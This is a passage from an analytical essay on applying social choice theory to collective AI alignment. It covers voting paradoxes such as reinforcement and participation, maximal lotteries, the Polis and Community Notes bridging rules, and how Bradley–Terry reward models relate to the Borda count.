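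A detailed specification can leave similar gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether responses complied with it. Each pair agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from reading the principles differently. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher, but developers most need guidance on the difficult ones.

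In its public consultation, OpenAI called the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" and gave this as one reason why the ranking depended on the model used. It cited, for example, the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could support several rankings of the same responses. OpenAI's reviewers knew the intended meaning, but they could not judge the hundreds of thousands of rankings the study needed.

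A new model can change the effect of a public decision even if the population and the wording of the principles stay the same. Suppose participants approve a principle after seeing how one model applies it, and the developer then trains a successor that applies it more strictly. The participants may no longer support what the assistant does, even though their views haven't changed.

Testing the new model on old pairs of responses might not reveal this. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that an assistant in use can ask a question, refuse, or give a partial answer, while a test with two fixed responses measures only the choice between them. A developer would also need to examine the new model's own responses.

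Legal scholarship offers a way to combine principles and cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) criticises *Collective Constitutional AI* for letting the model decide what the principles mean, and recommends that participants also discuss cases and how to draw analogies between them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that people choose principles and then decide sample cases to show what those principles mean. People who chose different principles would judge the same difficult cases, and the developer could record the decisions they agreed on for different reasons.

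The cautious participants and the doubters would agree in this way about the drug question. Recording their agreement would give the assistant a clear answer to that request without implying that they share a principle, but it would not settle the next request where their reasons lead to different answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes the method without testing it, and says experiments are needed to find out whether it improves alignment.

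## Can two groups agree separately and disagree once combined?

A developer may run the same consultation in several countries and pool the answers. Some voting rules guarantee that if two countries each choose option a, their pooled vote will also choose a, but no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner guarantees this.

### Three properties for a changing electorate

Reinforcement requires that if a rule picks the same option in two separate groups, even tied with others, that option also wins when the groups are combined. In that case, the full form also requires that only options that won in both groups win in the combined one. Without reinforcement, a developer could truthfully tell people in each country that option a had won there and then adopt option b. Whoever divides people into groups could also draw the boundaries so that a favoured option wins in each.

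The participation criterion requires that nobody gets a better result by staying away than by taking part. If a rule violates it, recruiting more people from an under-represented country could move the result away from what those people want.

Homogeneity requires that copying every voter the same number of times leaves the result unchanged, so only the share of people with each ranking matters. A rule that adopts any principle with at least 300 supporters is not homogeneous, because it could adopt more principles if the survey were twice as large, even if opinion were the same. Reweighting a sample relies on homogeneity, because it sets each group's share but not the total number of people. Homogeneity does not cover doubling the sample in only one country, because that changes the shares.

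### How a merger overturns a shared choice

In group 1, two people rank the options a, c, b; two rank them c, b, a; and two rank them b, a, c. Each option is ranked first, second and last twice, and the pairwise votes form a cycle, so any rule that treats all people and all options alike must produce a three-way tie. In group 2, two people rank the options a, b, c and one ranks them b, a, c.

| Group | a against b | b against c | a against c | Outcome |
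| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 (six people) | b wins 4–2 | c wins 4–2 | a wins 4–2 | Three-way tie |
| Group 2 (three people) | a wins 2–1 | b wins 3–0 | a wins 3–0 | a is the Condorcet winner |
| Combined (nine people) | b wins 5–4 | b wins 5–4 | a wins 7–2 | b is the Condorcet winner |

Option a is among the winners in both groups, so reinforcement requires it to win in the combined group. But b is now the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must choose b alone.

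Breaking the tie in group 1 does not avoid the contradiction. If the rule picked c there, relabeling the options in group 2 to make c its Condorcet winner would produce the same contradiction. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, use this example with two of the labels swapped. They report that the smallest number of people for which every such rule must violate reinforcement is nine for the weaker form and eight for the full form.

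A defender of pairwise majorities could reply that b deserved to win. Although group 1's result was a tie, its members preferred b to a by 4–2, which outweighed the 2–1 majority for a in group 2. The conflict can arise only if at least one group lacks a Condorcet winner. If a beats every other option in both groups, the majorities add up and a wins the pooled vote too.

### Rules that add up points

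A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each person's ranking, then adds up the points. Borda and plurality are scoring rules. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat all people and all options alike, the scoring rules are exactly those that satisfy reinforcement and continuity. Continuity means that when two groups are combined and one is large enough relative to the other, the larger group decides the result and the smaller one can only break ties.

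Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because an option with the most points in both groups must have the most in total. In the example, Borda gives a and b 6 points each in group 1, and 5 and 4 in group 2. Option a wins the combined vote by 11 points to 10, although five of the nine people prefer b. Borda and plurality also satisfy participation if a fixed order breaks ties, because a newcomer never gives an option more points than one they rank higher.

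Scoring rules also have a practical advantage. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, point out that each polling place can report just each candidate's point total, whereas a central office running an instant runoff needs the number of ballots with each ranking. Countries using a scoring rule could likewise pool their totals without sharing individual answers.

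Adding up scores does not guarantee reinforcement if the weight of a score depends on how many people contributed to it. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion contributes its mean rating times the fourth root of its number of raters. Suppose response X satisfies one criterion and response Y satisfies another. In the first country, 81 people rate X's criterion 3 on average, so it contributes 9, and one person rates Y's criterion 8. In the second country, one person rates X's criterion 9 and one rates Y's 8. X leads by 9 to 8 in both countries, but Y leads by about 9.5 to 9.2 when the data are pooled. The formula satisfies homogeneity, because copying everyone the same number of times multiplies every contribution by the same factor.

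Developers also make this choice when they train reward models, perhaps without realising it. Under idealised conditions, ordinary reward learning follows Borda, so it satisfies reinforcement if both groups compare the same responses. But Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace the raters' judgments on each pair with the majority view. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins, so b wins for the nine people above.

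### When taking part makes the result worse

One way to handle cycles is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose heaviest pairwise defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it always wins. Suppose six people rank four options as follows:

| People | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | b, d, c, a |
| 1 | a, b, d, c |
| 1 | d, c, a, b |

The heaviest defeat for b is 4–2 against a, and for c it is 4–2 against d. The other two options each have a heaviest defeat of 5–1, so b and c tie. Suppose the organisers break the tie in favour of b, and then someone who ranks the options a, b, c, d joins. Now b loses to a by 5–2, while c's heaviest defeat is only 4–3, so c wins. The newcomer prefers b to c and would have done better to stay away. If the organisers break the tie in favour of c, a newcomer who ranks the options d, c, b, a causes b to win, and would also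 have done better to stay away.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this problem is general. With four or more options and enough people, every rule that picks a single winner and always elects a Condorcet winner violates participation for some set of rankings. His proof used 25 people. Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced this to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), using software that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four options and up to 11 people, the software found a rule that meets both requirements and agrees with maximin in 99.8% of cases. A small committee choosing among four options could therefore use a rule with both properties, but no rule could guarantee both in a public consultation with a thousand people and at least four options.

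With only three options, maximin satisfies participation if a fixed order breaks its ties. Brandt, Dong and Peters prove that any other homogeneous rule that always elects a Condorcet winner and satisfies participation differs from maximin only in how it breaks ties.

### Majorities or consistency

A developer that wants a single, non-random winner must therefore decide which guarantee matters more. If it consults everyone at once and publishes one result, it may struggle to justify choosing an option when most people prefer a particular alternative. If it adds countries year by year and publishes each result, participants may find it harder to accept that pooling the groups reversed a result they had agreed on. I expect the second situation to become more common as consultations grow.

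Kemeny's rule for rankings is a partial exception. Each possible ranking gets one point every time it orders a pair of options the same way a participant does, and the rule chooses the ranking with the most points. A Condorcet winner always comes first. Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only rule producing rankings that satisfies strong versions of both reinforcement and Condorcet's requirement.

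The example of the nine people shows how it avoids the contradiction. In group 1, the rankings (a, c, b), (c, b, a) and (b, a, c) tie with 10 points each. Group 2 chooses (a, b, c) with 8 points. The groups have no winning ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't restrict the combined group's choice, which is (b, a, c) with 17 points.

This helps a developer that needs an order of priority among principles. A developer that needs only the top option still has the original problem, because a comes first in a winning ranking in each group but b comes first when the groups are combined. Brandt, Geist and Peters show that choosing the top of a Kemeny ranking can also violate participation with four options and only four people.

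### How often merging overturns a result

The best evidence from real elections concerns instant runoff, which can also violate reinforcement. McCune and Wilson collected 416 elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association, and reduced each to its last three candidates. In 103 of these elections (24.8%), the ballots could be split into two groups that would each elect the same candidate, even though that candidate lost when all the ballots were counted together.

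Many of those splits would group voters who have nothing in common. When McCune and Wilson allowed only splits along precinct boundaries, they found the paradox in 9 of 304 elections (3.0%). In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, for example, Nick Resnick won among voters in the two northernmost precincts and among everyone else, but lost overall.

The precinct figure is the better guide to consultations that pool countries, though it probably overstates the risk in one respect. McCune and Wilson searched for any grouping of precincts that produced the paradox, while a developer usually starts with countries whose boundaries are already fixed. Opinion may also differ more between countries than between precincts in one city, which could make the paradox more or less common.

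Simulated frequencies depend heavily on how the simulation generates votes. When McCune and Wilson placed voters and candidates on a line, about 17% of elections could be split in this way. When every voter chose a ranking at random, all elections could be split in this way. Neither these simulations nor the real elections show how often rules that always elect a Condorcet winner would violate reinforcement or participation.

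Those rules can fail reinforcement only if a group lacks a Condorcet winner, so the frequency of Condorcet winners gives some indication of the risk. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with 50. The risk is therefore probably small for a vote on three versions of a principle, but harder to dismiss when a language model has generated dozens of candidate responses.

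### Leaving the choice to chance

Scoring rules are consistent when groups merge, but duplicated options can change their results. For example, listing a restaurant's two floors as separate options can split its supporters' votes. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, under some mild conditions, no non-random rule can satisfy even the weaker form of reinforcement and also be unaffected by duplicates. One condition is that an extra voter can always break a tie, which excludes rules that avoid the problem by declaring very broad ties.

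A rule that returns probabilities can satisfy both requirements. Let m(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, and let a lottery give each option x a probability pₓ. The lottery is maximal if, for every option y,

Σₓ pₓ m(x, y) ≥ 0.

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, if the organisers draw one and hold a vote between it and any fixed rival, the rival does not win on average. At least one such lottery always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it receives a probability of 1.

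The 23 people who voted on political advice had no Condorcet winner. Advise beat balance by 1 vote, balance beat decline by 3, and decline beat advise by 7. Their maximal lottery gives balance a probability of 7/11, advise 3/11 and decline 1/11. The lottery's expected margin against decline, for instance, is (7 × 3 − 3 × 7)/11 = 0.

Merging groups adds their margins. If a lottery meets the condition in both groups, the sum for each rival is also at least 0 in the combined group, so the same lottery is still maximal. Adding duplicates of an option also leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. If a model generates ten wordings of "balance" that everyone ranks next to one another, "advise" keeps its probability of 3/11 and "decline" keeps its 1/11. The wordings share the remaining 7/11 in the proportions they would receive in a vote among themselves.

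Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that is consistent in these two ways, again under mild conditions. Their proof represented a population by the share of voters with each set of preferences, and Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters. Brandl and Brandt assume homogeneity but do not know whether the theorem needs it. They also show that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed list of options, maximal lotteries are still consistent in both ways, but other rules can qualify too.

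The theorem counts two groups as agreeing only if they produce the same lottery, which is a narrower idea of agreement than a participant might have. In the nine-person example, the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance in group 1 and selects option a with certainty in group 2. These lotteries differ, so the combined group can choose option b without violating reinforcement. A participant might still be surprised that option a has no chance in the combined group when it had a chance in one group and was certain to win in the other.

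Random choice does not fully solve the participation problem either. According to Brandt, Geist and Peters, rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can satisfy participation when voters cannot compare some lotteries. Under a stricter definition of participation, no such rule can satisfy it once there are 12 voters.

### Is a random choice acceptable for an AI system's values?

Brandl and colleagues expect most people to reject choosing the US president by lottery but accept choosing a small group's next meeting place that way. They think acceptance depends partly on how much randomness there is and how often the group decides. Maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, but a rule that picks one participant at random and adopts their favourite gives every first choice some chance, however few people share it. If that rule were used to set AI values, one participant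 with extreme views could decide them.

A developer could draw from the lottery once and train its system on the result. In the political advice example, there would then be a 1/11 chance that every user gets a system that declines such questions, although balance and advise were each far more likely. With only one draw, there would be no later draws to offset an unlikely result.

The developer could instead draw again for each conversation. Language models already vary their responses, and some training methods aim for a mixture of responses resembling a maximal lottery. Redrawing seems harmless for tone or length, but it would undermine a restriction. A user who wanted the assistant to name a party could keep asking in new conversations. With a 3/11 chance each time, they would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 96% of the time. Two people with the same request would also get different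 treatment for no reason the developer could give them.

Drawing once for each user would prevent repeated attempts by anyone with a single account, but it would make the unequal treatment permanent. Such inequality is hard to defend when the draw determines whether a patient receives a safety warning.

The probabilities can also represent shares of something divisible, such as time or money. If participants were dividing a safety budget among several priorities, the developer could fund each priority in proportion to its probability instead of drawing one at random. If a restriction cannot be divided and the lottery has more than one possible result, the developer could treat the question as unsettled and keep a cautious default while consulting people again.

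## Does agreement across groups last when the groups change?

A developer that pools consultations from several countries knows in advance who belongs to each group. Other rules, known as bridging rules, group people by their answers and favour whatever wins support across those groups. Polis, the platform used for *Collective Constitutional AI*, scores statements with one such rule, and the social network X uses another to choose which fact-checks to display. Newcomers can change the groups that a bridging rule identifies, and therefore what counts as agreement across them.

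### How Polis finds groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software processes votes. The software first puts them into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people never see most statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

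The software then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. Someone with few votes would otherwise land near the centre, because averages replace their missing votes, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre. The map can leave out most of the variation in the votes. In a consultation about Uber in Taiwan, its two dimensions captured 22% and 6.2% of it.

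Next, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the people on the map into groups of near neighbours. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the clearest separation. During a consultation, a new number must come out best four times in a row before the software adopts it.

Finally, the software estimates how likely a member of each group g is to agree with a statement c:

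P(g, c) = (agreements in g + 1) / (votes in g + 2).

The statement's score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when a group has cast few votes. If nobody in a group has voted on the statement, the estimate is 1/2, and if three people have voted and all agreed, it is 4/5. Small and colleagues call the score group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses "group-informed consensus". *Collective Constitutional AI* used Small and colleagues' score with two groups, which gave values from 0.04 to 0.96.

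### Protection against a large bloc

Each group contributes one factor to the product, whatever its size. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 86.5% support overall but scores only about 0.10. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores about 0.42. Small and colleagues designed the score this way to guard against a tyranny of the majority.

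For the same reason, the score barely changes when a group grows or shrinks. In the medical example, the majority vote on leaving out safety warnings changed once patients outnumbered health workers, but the score stayed at about 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). Someone who thinks every person should count equally may see this as a defect, because the score doesn't reflect that most users are now patients.

The relative sizes of groups can change even during a consultation. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) examined a 2020 budget consultation in Austin, Texas, and found that each opinion cluster's share of the votes shifted in a way not typical of 14 participatory budgeting elections. A rule that ignores group size would cope well with such a shift if the groups were fixed categories, such as health workers and patients. Polis, however, recalculates its groups as votes arrive.

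### A reversal without a changed vote

Suppose 100 people in each of two opinion groups have voted on statements S and T. Newcomers then join and vote only on other statements. Their votes change how the algorithm groups people, and it now splits group 2 into halves of 50.

| Statement | Agreements in group 1 | Agreements in group 2 | Score with two groups | Agreements in the halves of group 2 | Score with three groups |
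| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 90 | 80 | 0.708 | 50 and 30 | 0.522 |
| T | 82 | 82 | 0.662 | 41 and 41 | 0.531 |

S was ahead before the split and T is ahead after it, although nobody changed a vote on either statement. To see why, leave out the added 1 and 2. If a share p of a group agrees, splitting it into equal halves with shares p + d and p − d replaces the factor p with

(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d².

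Both statements lose because p² is smaller than p. S also loses d², because its support was uneven within group 2.

A defender of the score could reply that the split revealed that agreement on S was narrower than it first appeared, because two-fifths of the people in one half of group 2 don't support S. This reply is good if the halves differ in a lasting way that matters for the decision, but much weaker if the newcomers only made the algorithm switch from one reasonable grouping to another.

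A fixed cut-off also becomes harder to reach as the number of groups grows. In the example, T has 82% support in every group both times, but its score falls from 0.662 to 0.531. The cut-off in *Collective Constitutional AI* was 0.723. If all groups are equally supportive, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach it with two groups, about 90% with three, and about 94% with five. A developer that kept the same cut-off for a population that split into more groups would therefore adopt fewer principles, even if each group were just as supportive as before.

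Taking the kth root of the score, where k is the number of groups, would largely fix the problem with the threshold, since T would score 0.814 before the split and 0.810 after it. The order would still reverse, because S would fall from 0.842 to 0.805, below T. Ranking only by support in the least supportive group would have put T first both times, though a split can change the results of that rule too.

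### How stable are the groups?

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis consultations. Polis starts each calculation from its previous result, so the groups it reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff calculated how many groups Polis would have found from the final votes alone. The recalculated number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 consultations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but a developer using them would have had different scores and perhaps a different list of principles.

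Chance within the algorithm was a much smaller problem. When Gelauff ran the software from six random starting points, it produced identical groups in 97.8% of cases. But Gelauff could not reproduce the groups Polis had reported, because the exported data leave out the intermediate calculations. An outsider who has every vote may therefore be unable to check why a statement received its score.

Polis reported two groups in about three-quarters of the consultations. This is weak evidence that opinion usually splits into two camps, since two is the smallest number the software considers. If a population has no real division, the software will still divide it, and a statement with 80% support in both groups will score about 0.64.

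Missing votes are probably a more serious source of instability. In consultations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements, so most entries in the vote table were averages. The gaps are not random, because the software is designed to show popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports should have 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if both are equally useful for telling the groups apart. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a common alternative, predicting each missing vote from patterns in the votes people cast.

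Some evidence suggests that opinion groups do not depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) found that three clustering methods gave consistent results on survey and simulated data. But methods that agree on the groups in one set of people can all produce different groups once others join.

Gelauff's tests did not resample the voters or delete votes, so they don't show how often a slightly different set of participants would have produced different opinion groups. A developer could test this on its own consultation by repeatedly drawing a random sample of participants, finding the groups again, and counting how often each statement stays above the cut-off. Deleting a random tenth of the votes would show how much missing votes affect the results. Neither test can show what happens when people with entirely new views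 join, but a statement that often falls below the cut-off in these tests is unlikely to stay above it after a larger change.

### Measuring disagreement along a line

Community Notes, the system on X, does not need to choose a number of groups. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform used simple majority rule until 28 February 2022. It then introduced a model that predicts the rating of note n by user u as

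r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generously the user rates, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The model uses only the ratings to place the user at fᵤ and the note at fₙ on a line. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. X displays notes with a high iₙ, although its full system adds other models and filters.

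Suppose 90 raters are at 1 on the line and 10 are at −1, and ignore μ and iᵤ. The first camp rates note A 0.9 on average and the second rates it 0.1. The model can fit these ratings exactly with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.4. Both camps rate note B 0.7 on average, so it has iₙ = 0.7 and fₙ = 0. Note A has the higher overall average, 0.82, but note B does better under the bridging rule. Changing the camps to 50 raters each would not change either value of iₙ.

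Real estimates are less tidy, because the model also penalises large values to avoid inferring too much from a few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the fitting process attributes as much of the variation in ratings as it can to viewpoint. A note then gets a high iₙ only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Placing participants along a line instead of in groups avoids the sudden drop in scores that occurs when Polis adds a group. But a single line can represent only one dimension of disagreement, and a new population may disagree along more than one.

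### Countries and topics with other divisions

X developed the model in the United States, where researchers often describe politics with a single left–right scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, tested it in 13 countries. They estimated users' politics from which members of parliament they followed, then compared these estimates with users' positions on the line inferred from ratings. In every country the line matched the main political divide, which is good evidence that the method can find such a divide outside the population it was built for.

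A procedure can identify a divide between groups without finding agreement across it. In four countries, X displayed a smaller share of notes about an election than of all notes from the same period.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

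By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the rule systematically leaves polarising content without notes. But election notes may also be worse on average, so we can't tell from these figures alone how many of the missing notes deserved to appear. DiResta describes a clearer case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, in which a post falsely claimed that a candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none won enough agreement to appear.

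Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that one line misses part of the disagreement. They fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and separately tested, on newer data, how well it predicted ratings it had not seen. Adding a second line reduced the prediction error by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the first line as left–right politics and the second, more tentatively, as trust in institutions. This is compatible with the 13-country result, because a model with one line can capture the main divide and still miss another.

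The second dimension matters more for some topics than others. Notes on immigration and elections varied mostly along the first dimension, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza varied about as much along the second. To test whether the second dimension reflected more than a difference between topics, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects.

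Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had displayed 71.5% of those that divided people least along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A two-line model would not get the missing notes displayed under the present rule, because their estimated helpfulness was low with either model. X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more permissive. Developers who use a bridging rule for AI principles would face the same choice, and better data would not settle it.

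A new population can also be too small to show agreement. Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X displayed 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek display rate rose to 11.68%, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. They recommend recruiting more raters in small language communities rather than lowering the standard there, because a coordinated group could take over a small pool more easily.

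Meta, which owns Facebook, asked its Oversight Board how to introduce a similar feature outside the United States. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that the board advised withholding it from countries with conflict and high polarisation. Agreement across groups would be most valuable in those countries, but a rule that requires it may produce very little there.

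### Small minorities and bland agreement

Polis protects a minority only if its algorithm puts that minority in a group of its own. Suppose 30 people in a group of 500 all oppose a statement. They can lower that group's support by at most 6 percentage points. If the algorithm put them in their own group instead, their votes would multiply the statement's score by 1/32, which is effectively a veto.

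Organisers can avoid this by naming the groups in advance, such as patients or speakers of a particular language. The definitions of the groups then stay the same when newcomers join, and a small group cannot be merged into a larger one. But the organisers must decide which differences matter, a judgment that Polis is designed to leave to the participants' votes.

Bridging rules also protect less well against small, active groups than against large blocs. On Community Notes, the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings, so they strongly influence where the model places the line. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. They also cite the argument in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that consensus rules pressure minority raters to follow the majority. That paper proposes weighting raters by their demonstrated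 reliability, and on Community Notes data its method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.73%. This improvement does not show that minority raters would feel freer to disagree.

Another objection is that statements acceptable to everyone tend to be bland. The consultation on Uber is a partial counterexample. Participants split into one group for Uber and one against, but both supported requiring drivers to have liability insurance, a specific and useful rule. Wording also mattered, since opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A bridging score can therefore reward people for finding a version of a proposal that their opponents accept.

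Such agreement may also earn trust. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, reports that Community Notes appear widely trusted across the political spectrum, though they are often slow and limited on polarising subjects. A fact-checking system can display nothing, but an AI assistant has to respond when a user asks about a contested subject, even if only to refuse.

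## What happens to reward models when the raters or the responses change?

Community Notes scores notes that people have already rated. A reward model has a harder task, because it must also score responses that no rater has seen. Its scores depend on who made the comparisons, which responses they compared, and how the model generalises from those to others.

### How comparisons become scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer y to z with probability

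σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 point predicts 73% support, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which adds up the following over all comparisons:

log(1 + e^(−(score of preferred response − score of rejected response))).

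Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this method ranks responses as the Borda count does. Suppose raters make an unlimited number of comparisons between responses to one prompt, the developer draws both responses independently from the same pool, and the model can give each response any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. When the loss is as low as possible, a tiny change to r(y) cannot lower it further, so its derivative is zero. This requires

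average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is how often y beats a random response from the pool, which is its Borda score, rescaled. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher r.

Suppose three raters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Response b has a Borda score of 7, a has 6 and c has 2. If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model's fitted scores are about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. The model predicts that 42% of raters prefer a to b, although 60% do. All five raters prefer b to c, but only three prefer a to c, and this difference raises b's score above a's. If c is removed, a gets the higher score because three of the five raters prefer it to b.

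Halpern and colleagues say the effect favours widely acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority strongly supports. Critics usually object that bland responses then do better than distinctive ones that some raters love and others dislike.

### The pool of responses and the pool of raters

The order of a and b also depends on how common c is. If c makes up a share s of the pool, b's average win rate exceeds a's by 0.5s − 0.1, so b ranks above a only if c makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A developer that used a newer model to write the candidate responses could move c's share across that threshold without noticing, and the same five raters would then produce a different ranking.

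A change in the raters can also reverse the order. If one of the two people who rank b first leaves, a leads by 6 points to 5 because the remaining raters, as a group, want something different. But the order can also change when the raters stay the same. The loss counts each comparison equally, so a rater who makes 100 comparisons has 100 times the influence of a rater who makes one. If the two people who rank b first each make twice as many comparisons as the others, b beats a by 4 to 3 even without c. A developer could therefore change the result just by redistributing work among the same raters.

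### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose the pool contains four slightly different wordings of a, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. Response c is now only one-sixth of the pool, so a overtakes b. Nobody's opinion has changed, and the extra wordings add no information about what people want.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and co-authors consider a training method robust if, when a response nearly identical to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same score and other scores barely change. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails this test, but a weighted version passes it.

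The weights come from a space in which similar responses lie close together. Each point in the space belongs to the nearest response in the pool, and a response's weight is its share of the space. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights, and a small penalty discourages extreme scores. If a, b and c originally had a third of the space each, the four wordings of a would share a's third. Response c would keep its third, and b would stay ahead.

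The developer still has to decide what "similar" means. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, but a measure that treated them as near-duplicates could cause serious errors. Such a measure would also violate the proof's assumption that raters' preferences change only gradually as responses become less similar.

Groups of raters can also differ on whether two responses are duplicates. Two German replies that differ only in using the formal or informal word for "you" may seem interchangeable to one group of users, while another group finds one of them rude. A similarity measure that worked for the first group could hide a difference the second cares about.

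### A unanimous preference that the model reverses

In 2024 Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig mapped social choice theory onto training from human feedback, but voting theorems must be applied to such training with care. Halpern and colleagues warn that a purely classical treatment misses the need to generalise and the fact that people experience the trained system, not the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data and too optimistic when conditions change.

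Unanimity is a good example. The Borda count always respects a unanimous preference, but a reward model that scores every response from a few shared features may not. Suppose raters compare every pair of these four answers equally often:

| Answer | Length | Sources cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 100 words | 0 |
| Medium | 200 words | 0 |
| Medium with a source | 200 words | 1 |
| Long | 500 words | 10 |

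When two answers differ in length, 80% of the raters choose the longer one and 20% choose the shorter one. When the lengths are equal, everyone chooses the answer with more sources. So they all prefer the medium-length answer with a source to the one without.

The reward model gives a fixed number of points per 100 words and another per source. The best fit is about 0.70 points per 100 words and −0.08 points per source, so the medium answer with a source scores lower.

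This happens because raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time whether it is 100 or 400 words longer. At 0.70 points per 100 words, length alone would predict that 94% prefer the long answer to the short one. The long answer has the most sources, so deducting points for sources lowers this prediction to 88%, which is closer to the actual 80%. This improves the overall fit even though the model gets the unanimous pair wrong. Scores such as 11 points per 100 words and 1 point per source would have ranked every pair as most raters do, but they would have fitted the size of the majorities much worse.

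If the population changes so that only 60% prefer longer answers, the best fit gives each source about +0.06 points, and the medium answer with a source scores higher. But this fit wrongly scores the short answer slightly above the medium one without a source, which 60% prefer. Opinion about sources was unanimous in both populations, and only the disagreement about length changed. A reward model can therefore match a unanimous preference in one population and reverse it in another because opinion changed about something else.

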